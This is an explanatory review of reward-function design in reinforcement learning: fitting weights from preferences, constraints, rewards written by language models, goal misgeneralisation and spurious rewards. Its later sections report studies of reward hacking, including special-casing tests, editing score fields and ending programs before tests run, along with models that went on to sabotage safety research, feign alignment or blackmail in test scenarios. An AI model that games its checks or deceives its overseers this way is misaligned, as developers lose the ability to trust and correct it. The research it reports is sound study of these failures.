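Someone who can't say how many seconds of delay a collision is worth can often say which of two runs is better. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula that developers use to train reward models for chatbots, can also turn such choices into weights. Here P, the predicted probability that the person prefers run A to run B, depends on the difference between the two returns, G(A) − G(B), instead of the difference between two scores. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to make the person's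 actual choices more probable. The standard error measure, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, reducing this error changes each weight by

η · (1 − P) · (x(A) − x(B))

where x is the total of that reward term over the run and η is the learning rate.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery, −0.5 for a collision and −0.1 per step. The lobby route (10 steps, one collision) earns 8.5 and the corridor route (20 steps, no collision) earns 8. The owner prefers the corridor, but the model gives that choice a probability of only 38%. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, one update moves the collision weight from −0.5 to −0.506 and the step weight from −0.1 to −0.038. The corridor now earns 9.24 and the lobby 9.12.

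The routes are now ranked correctly, but the update mostly reduced the penalty for delay, because the routes differ by ten steps and only one collision. The owner may instead have wanted a larger penalty for collisions. To determine which the owner meant, the algorithm needs other comparisons, such as one between a fast and a slow run without collisions.

Cross-entropy also gives a lot of influence to mistaken choices. If the model strongly favours B and the person picks A by accident, 1 − P is close to 1 and the weights get a large push in the wrong direction. In January 2026, Muslimani and colleagues proposed an alternative called Soft-TAC. It is a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which by itself can't guide small adjustments because it changes only when a pair of runs switches order. Soft-TAC raises the average, over all pairs, of

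tanh(α · (G(preferred run) − G(other run)))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The parameter α controls how quickly it flattens. With α = 1, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 0.5 points strongly affects the weights, but a pair ranked wrongly by 5 points has almost no effect. Under cross-entropy, the second pair would have one of the strongest effects. This protects against errors in the data, but it could also keep Soft-TAC from learning much from correct choices if the starting weights are very wrong.

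In Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight weights to 148 comparisons by one person. The trained agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Soft-TAC's success rate was significantly higher than the 20% achieved with weights that participants had tuned without an alignment score, but the standard hand-set weights achieved 100%. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they trained a neural network on several people's ratings and used it as the reward function. Agents trained with it earned an average return of about 1,011 on the environment's own reward, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on that reward.

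The results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7. To produce fast driving, the team labelled 1,429 pairs of runs by lap time and fitted only the weight on progress. Cross-entropy lowered that weight from the default of 1.0 to 0.5, and Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0. The average best lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276.0 with the default reward and 277.7 with cross-entropy. The team then fitted the weights for overtaking and collisions to 118 preferences for aggressive or timid driving. Soft-TAC's aggressive agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but they didn't finish in significantly better positions.

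These experiments show that preferences can adjust a few weights in a reward that already works. The other weights stayed fixed, and experts had chosen the terms. Once the progress term dominates the return, raising its weight further doesn't change the ranking of the runs, so the lap-time data can't show whether 7 is a better weight than 10.

### The Shi and Knox framework

Choosing the terms is part of the process that Shi and Knox (2026) propose in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August. It starts from a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer lists every objective and repeatedly asks why each one matters until the answers stop leading to anything more basic. For each basic objective, the designer then finds at least one measurable outcome. Their example is a car journey:

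| Stated objectives | Basic objective | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Save time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Save money | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Avoid collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Avoid discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

If an objective has no measurable outcome, the designer breaks it into more concrete parts. If the outcome can't be observed during training, the designer measures one of its causes instead. If an agent could game the measure, the designer adds others, so that gaming all of them at once would require something close to the intended behaviour.

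This step still depends on judgement. For example, peak acceleration is a poor measure of collisions, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child scores badly, while one that gently scrapes a cyclist scores well.

The list will usually contain more outcomes than the reward needs. In the second step, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and scores every variable on a drawback of using it, such as the difficulty of measuring it. The designer also marks the outcomes the reward must account for. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The task is to select variables that cover every marked outcome with the lowest total score.

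Suppose speed and route length together determine trip duration and fuel use. Measuring fuel use costs 4, and measuring each of the other three costs 1. Selecting duration and fuel use directly costs 5, while selecting speed and route length costs 2 and is enough to determine both.

For larger graphs, Shi and Knox model the graph as a network of water pipes. Each variable is a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and water flows along the arrows from the first causes to the marked outcomes. The set of pipes with the lowest total capacity that stops all flow when closed is the valid selection with the lowest total cost. Standard maximum-flow algorithms find it quickly.

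The method requires a known causal graph without loops. Where two variables influence each other, as trip time and collisions do, the designer has to remove one of the arrows. The pipe example also shows a gap between this step and the next, because trip duration is route length divided by speed, and no weighted sum of length and speed equals that. Shi and Knox expect designers to build such non-linear relations into the terms, but the selection step doesn't check that they have. Rewarding speed instead of duration also shifts the reward from the outcome towards the means of achieving it, which Knox has warned against.

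The third step finds the weights by asking the owner to choose between hypothetical runs. Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes saved and dollars saved, with weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative. On a graph with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical one, the possible weights fill the upper right quarter. The algorithm asks whether the owner would pay $30 more to arrive 30 minutes sooner. Someone with weights w₁ and w₂ would accept if

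30w₁ − 30w₂ > 0

so the question cuts the quarter in two along the diagonal line w₁ = w₂. If the owner accepts, the algorithm discards everything above the line. Only the ratio matters, so we can scale the weights to add up to 1 and follow w₁ alone:

| Price of arriving 30 minutes sooner | Cut at w₁ = | Owner's answer | Remaining range of w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.5 | Accept | 0.5 to 1 |
| $90 | 0.75 | Decline | 0.5 to 0.75 |
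| $50 | 0.625 | Accept | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, a minute is worth between $1.67 and $3. Ten answers would narrow w₁ to a range of about 0.001. When the reward has more terms, each question cuts a region with more dimensions, and the algorithm places the cut near the region's centre so that either answer removes a large part of it. The number of questions grows roughly as the number of weights times a logarithmic factor that depends on the required precision.

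Because every cut passes through the remaining region, the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the algorithm can't detect a mistake. If the owner's true w₁ is 0.7 and the owner wrongly declines the first offer, the algorithm permanently discards the true weights, and later answers push the estimate towards 0.5 without producing a conflict. Soft-TAC tolerates errors much better. The questions are also the kind of hypothetical trade-off that Roijers and colleagues say people find difficult.

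Shi and Knox present the process and its theory but report no experiment or user study, so nobody yet knows whether non-experts could follow the process or whether the resulting rewards would train good agents.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from a reward function the designer has already written, but does not take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Inverse Reward Design* with the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered and which the reward does not score sensibly. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

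The human supplies the written reward and the environments for which it was intended. The algorithm assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those environments:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return in training)

The true return in training is what the behaviour produced by the written reward would earn under the true reward. A higher β means more trust in the designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the written one. Alice's training maps contain no lava, so rewards that differ only in their weight on lava fit the evidence equally well, and the algorithm remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

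The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty in mind. Suppose every step costs 1, the direct path takes six steps with two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. Three weights on lava are equally likely:

| Weight on lava | Return of direct path | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| **Average** | **−6** | −10 |
| **Worst case** | −26 | **−10** |

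A robot that maximises the average return still crosses the lava, because averaging gives the same result as assigning lava a weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path whose worst possible return is highest, so it takes the detour.

In gridworld experiments, this robot entered lava much less often than one that optimized the reward as written. It also avoided a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, by going to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method still helped when the robot had 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the reward then depended non-linearly on the raw measurements, which made the inference harder.

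The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like. If the red squares had been gold, it would have taken the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. To estimate the probabilities, their algorithm also has to solve many planning problems, which was feasible in a small gridworld but is hard in complex environments. The algorithm can recover the true reward only if one of the rewards it considers is close to the true one.

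### Designing one reward per environment

The same idea can make the reward easier to write. A designer often corrects the weights for one environment and finds that they now fail in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and the rewards are combined afterwards.

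Suppose a robot behaves correctly on one map if the grass penalty is above 0.5, and on another if it is below 2. A designer working on one map at a time might write 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The average of the two, 2.55, fails on the second map. But if the algorithm treats each number only as evidence that the resulting behaviour was right, it can narrow the penalty to between 0.5 and 2, and the robot can plan with a value in the middle of that range.

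Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on gridworlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants used sliders to set the weights, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Designing for each environment separately took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible true return) on new environments. The advantage remained when the researchers applied the same inference to the rewards designed for all environments together.

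In further gridworld tests, the method had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-off was easy with or without the method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The time saved was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

The studies made the task easier than real reward design because participants saw the correct path and only had to find weights that reproduced it. A real designer also has to decide what the robot should do. The environments must still cover the situations that matter, because combining the separate rewards adds no information about hazards such as lava.

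### Constraints in place of weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit, such as a maximum number of collisions, and the algorithm finds the penalty. This helps when the designer knows how many collisions are acceptable but not what penalty a collision deserves. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to video game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

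The researchers first used ordinary reward weights to try to train an agent that met every requirement and did well at the task, testing seven values for each weight. With one requirement, many of the weights worked. With two, only 2 of 49 combinations worked, and with three, none of 343 did. Some combinations might have succeeded with longer training, but hundreds of longer runs would be impractical for most designers.

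The constrained version checks at each step whether the unwanted behaviour occurs. The agent trains on its normal reward minus a *multiplier*, λ, for every step on which it does. After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η · (measured rate − permitted rate)

If the result is negative, λ becomes 0. Suppose the delivery robot may touch people on at most 1% of steps, the latest batch shows 6%, λ is 2 and η is 10. The new λ is 2 + 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 2.5, so each step with contact subtracts 2.5 from the reward. The penalty keeps rising until the contact rate falls to 1%. If the rate later falls to 0.4%, the next update lowers λ by 0.06, which gives fast delivery slightly more relative weight in the reward.

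This worked when Roy and colleagues imposed one requirement at a time. With five at once, the agent met all the requirements but never learned to reach the goal. A multiplier can also grow without limit until the agent finds a way to comply. When the researchers temporarily imposed an impossible rule against touching the ground, training collapsed. They fixed this by scaling the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to always add up to 1. They also added a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs, and let that constraint's multiplier raise the weight on the main reward. The agent then met all five requirements and completed the task. The approach also worked with four requirements in a larger game world, after up to 50 million steps of training.

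Reward functions for walking robots also often have ten or more terms, and tuning them can take months, according to Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They replaced most of these terms with constraints, such as limits on joint angles and speeds, many of which an engineer can read from the robot's specifications. Three reward terms remained, and the team adjusted only one weight to train controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. Their method adds a penalty that rises steeply as the robot approaches a limit, and it relaxes limits that the current policy can't yet meet. They used this approach instead of self-adjusting multipliers, which can make training unstable.

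Multipliers also react slowly, which matters when a robot learns in the real world and any fall may break it. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) recalculates the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limits. For one limit, the penalty's weight is the ratio of the estimated value to the limit, squared, up to a maximum of 1, and forward speed gets the rest. If the limit on tilt is 0.2 radians (about 11°) and the estimated tilt is 0.1, the penalty's weight is 0.25 and speed's is 0.75. At an estimated tilt of 0.2, speed has no weight. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty, so the robot usually reacts before it reaches the limit.

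In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained this way reached 0.6 metres per second and exceeded the tilt limit once in 50,000 steps. With a carefully tuned fixed penalty, the robot was about as safe but reached only 0.3 metres per second. A method with self-adjusting multipliers allowed tilts of around 20°. Using the first method, the physical robot then learned to walk in about an hour, without falling in any of five trials. The first method didn't prevent falls in a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable. It also doesn't handle quantities that build up over time, such as drift from a position.

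A constraint can control only what the designer measures. A limit on the share of steps with contact counts a brush against a sleeve the same as a broken ankle, and it gives the robot no incentive to reduce contact below the limit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld (2026)* derives a guarantee on true performance from a cap on a measured cost, but the researchers built the gap between the proxy and the true objective into the environment, and designers of real systems rarely know what that gap is.

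Limits on averages can also produce behaviour the designer didn't expect. The robot described earlier could be fast (10 for speed, 0 for safety), careful (0 and 10) or balanced (4 and 4). If the owner requires an average safety score of at least 4 and otherwise wants speed, the best policy is to be fast on 60% of days and careful on 40%, which averages 6 for speed. To get the balanced policy, the owner has to apply the limit to each day.

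### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the whole reward function, terms included, if somebody supplies a way to score the results. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Eureka*, using GPT-4 and simulated robots. The human supplies a description of the task, the code of the simulator and a task metric. Eureka then works in rounds:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
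2. The system trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. It scores the policies on the task metric and keeps the best reward function.
4. It gives the language model that function, its score and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

Eureka ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for up to 400 training runs per task. Its rewards were compared with those supplied with the 29 tasks, which the researchers who designed the tasks had written. The paper's headline figure is that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. That figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results describe Eureka's rewards as equal to or better than the human ones on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%.

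The comparison shows that a large automated search can beat a carefully written reward, but not that GPT-4 understood the tasks better than the experts did. Eureka could test hundreds of candidates against the same metric later used in the comparison. The researchers did, however, use training settings that suited the human rewards. Removing the record of individual reward terms from its feedback lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks tested, so the language model did use that information. Starting from a human reward also helped on the tasks they tried, even when that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter and worse at combining them, which fits the difficulties experts had in Hungry Thirsty.

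Later systems change the search procedure. RF-Agent explores a tree of possible revisions, while *R²E* (2026) gives language models different roles in the search. Eureka remains a common point of comparison. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran Eureka's loop as a baseline, using GPT-6 Astra, but with only two rounds of two candidates.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is the most careful comparison so far. In it, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh rebuilt 14 methods in one framework and tested six with equal training budgets. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions, did best overall, and the others performed similarly. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the policy that had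 scored highest on its own reward during training, rather than the last one.

The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, which came first and second across 21 tasks. ERA-S ranks candidates by the reward that comes with each benchmark. ERA-U has no access to that reward and relies on a model that judges from images whether the robot has completed the task. ERA-U's ranking shows that a search can work without a numerical task metric if a model can judge the result.

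### When the score is wrong

All these searches select whatever scores highest, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the score. Suppose 79 of 80 reward functions each produce a robot that walks normally and scores 0.7, and one produces a robot that lurches and scores 0.8. The search keeps the reward function that produced the lurching robot and generates more like it. A person tuning the reward by hand and watching the results would probably reject it.

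Something similar happened in the benchmark experiments, where 9 of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers rated the videos and judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the reward was at fault, the team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

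Unnatural movement may be harmless, and the two raters agreed less about it than about whether the robot had completed its task. But in another simulated task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons. That force is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Replacing the numerical score with a model that watches the robot doesn't solve this problem. Human ratings of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly for tasks that involved assisting patients (0.36) or controlling humanoids (0.26). People can see whether a button is down, but they can't easily see force or judge the speed of an awkward gait. In some clips, the camera angle hid the relevant outcome and the model gave a rating anyway,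 which the researchers noticed only because people checked the videos.

People can correct some faults by describing them. In one Eureka experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and the language model revised the reward. Of 20 people who compared the results, most preferred the new gait, which was slower but more stable. This helps with faults that are visible on video. Video may not show the force on a patient's arm, so to limit it, someone has to realise that force matters and add a measurement of it to the score or to the information the judge receives.

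## Why the same reward can produce different behaviour

All these methods try to improve the reward function, which helps only if the reward function is causing the problem. If a bad run receives no more reward than a corrected one, the cause is probably something else. It may be the training algorithm, since reward functions that worked with one algorithm in the Hungry Thirsty task often failed with another. It may also be the training environments, what the model learned in pretraining, the data and prompts used in later training, or what the model believes about its grader. Researchers have studied these causes by keeping the reward fixed, or replacing it with random rewards, and changing something else.

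### Training environments

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. This reward matches the goal exactly. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

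The agent could still get past enemies and obstacles but used that skill to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent in a new situation dies or gets stuck.

In the training levels, an agent that runs right and an agent that looks for the coin both earn a reward of 10 every time, so the training algorithm can't distinguish the two policies by their returns. The agent ends up with whichever policy is easier to learn, and running right appears to be easier than recognising a coin and heading for it.

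A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into some by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent was looking for the coin and needed more practice.

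Changing the training levels largely solved the problem without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels helped further. If an agent that runs right hits 55% of randomly placed coins, it misses the coin in 0.9% of all levels (45% of 2%) and earns an average reward of 9.91 per level instead of 10. Training can then favour looking for the coin, because doing so earns slightly more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

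Other tasks need more variation during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Training environments sometimes leave the goal unclear. Another maze agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A designer who wanted yellow things and a designer who wanted lines would have written the same reward, so the agent could have learned which goal was intended only from different training mazes.

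An agent can also learn to value something that is only a means to the reward. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys brought no reward, and the delay lowered the agent's discounted return.

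Environments can also contain loopholes, which developers can find by comparing returns. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with built-in flaws, such as a score field that the model can edit. Models often learned to exploit the flaws, and their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed level or improved. A developer who suspects a loophole can close it, train again with the same reward, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

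### Random rewards

Researchers can test how much a reward contributes by replacing it with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Training with GRPO and a reward for correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Rewards with little or no connection to correctness often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

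Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can change the probability of a token. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, rewards that would move it further in the same direction have no effect.

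*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can favour tokens that are already likely. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, only downward pushes count, and below 0.4, only upward ones do. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never gets the downward correction but still gets the upward one if it falls below 0.68. On average, random rewards therefore make likely tokens even likelier.

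The model then does more of what it already tended to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote its reasoning as code, without running the code, in 65% of answers. After training with spurious rewards, it did so in more than 90%. Because Qwen2.5-Math's answers are more often correct when it reasons in code, strengthening this habit can raise its score without teaching it any mathematics.

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word, and whether they could answer the problem without seeing all of it. They did the same with LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems:

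| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: completes the problem exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: gives the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

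Part of the original gain may also come from the prompt format. Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the problems were in the official chat format. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement during training brought it back to the level it could already reach without that format.

Memorised problems can't explain every gain from spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, although Llama almost never reasons in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help a strong model because it produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce by accident, and rejects both clipping and contamination as the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

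### The same answers and rewards, but different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo 2, whose developers have published copies from many points in training. They compared a copy from the end of pretraining with one trained on only 5 billion more tokens, early in midtraining, a stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text.

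The researchers had each copy write answers to newly generated arithmetic problems and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times:

| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
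| Pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Midtraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The midtraining copy gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. But the 80% is misleading, because that run's gain of 66.5 points accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points in its row's average. The other 15 runs gained an average of only about 0.4 points. The last row is better evidence, because its average gain is still 11.7 points without the best run.

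In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens and trained a slightly later copy on them, again with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, so the gains must come from skills the model already had.

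Random rewards are still a poor way to train a model. Across twelve copies of the model from midtraining, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

A copy of the model saved early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average when rewarded for correct answers. The copy from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from the same reward, although its starting accuracy was only 2.5%. A developer who tried this reward only on the early copy would wrongly conclude that the reward was useless.

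Pretraining also affects whether a model exploits a flawed reward. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it, and cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

A rise in test scores doesn't prove that a new reward works. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a comparison run with spurious rewards, such as random ones. If random rewards produce most of the same gain, the new reward's design explains little of it.

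### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining can also influence whether a model behaves well. The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from it how an AI system is expected to act. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations.

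The researchers then asked each model what it would do in thousands of scenarios as an AI assistant, with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The table gives how often each model chose the misaligned action:

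| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The improvement on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

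All four models then went through identical training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with extra documents about aligned AI.

This result shows that differences from pretraining can persist through the same later training, but it was a weak test because the safety examples in the later training were mostly about misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. A reward aimed directly at deception might have closed the gap. After the later training, the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one with ordinary pretraining, so bad text does not always lead to worse behaviour. This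 may be because training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model has already learned to represent.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training models to understand the document describing their intended behaviour improved how they generalised from later alignment training. But *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar documents often did not survive further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Both findings may be right, since the benefit probably depends on the documents and on what the later training rewards.

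### Perfect labels and the wrong reasoning

A model can learn to cheat even if training never reinforces an answer that cheats. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed this with GPT-4o-mini:

1. They gave the model coding problems that came with one incorrect test. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. The model did this in 28% of its answers.
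2. They threw away every answer that cheated and kept 146 honest ones, along with the reasoning before each answer.
3. They trained the model on the honest answers but removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt.

The filter was equivalent to a perfect grader that gives 1 to honest answers and 0 to hacks. Yet the trained model cheated significantly more often than before training on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on honest answers with the original prompt, cheating decreased.

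The model's reasoning seems to explain this. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was incorrect. Training reinforces everything in a response, as it did with OpenAI's goblins, so the model learned to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to.

Cheating can then increase even though every training example ends honestly. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10% of its answers and does it in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. If training makes it consider special-casing in 50% of its answers but do it in only a fifth of those, it cheats 10% of the time. For a model that already considers it in 90% of answers, the same drop from half to a fifth would reduce cheating from 45% to 18%. The results for other models fit this pattern. Training on the same data increased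 cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the encouragement from the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in.

The experiment covered one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Several readers of the post suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. The experiment still shows that training can teach the wrong thing even when the grader labels every answer correctly.

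### How the training prompt frames a hack

Including a request for unwanted behaviour in training prompts can reduce how much of that behaviour a model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this method, called *inoculation prompting*, by training models on examples of unwanted behaviour, such as code that cheats on tests, and adding an instruction to behave that way to the prompts. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour but still learned most of the skills in the examples. With the instruction, a model can learn to cheat when asked, instead of learning to cheat by default as it would from the same examples without the instruction.

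The training prompt also affects how far misbehaviour spreads. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to exploit flawed coding environments during reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny recount that these models went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack but did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

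Jose and Stastny, who work with Redwood Research, reproduced this with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured misbehaviour with simulated conversations and two scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

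Models that learned to hack under an ordinary prompt became clearly more misaligned, while models trained in a version of the environment without loopholes did not. Other models had a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They also learned to hack, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. Both groups that learned to hack had the same problems and reward, so the difference in misalignment came from the prompt.

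Jose and Stastny also tried putting the same message into documents instead of the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debates and approving of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them.

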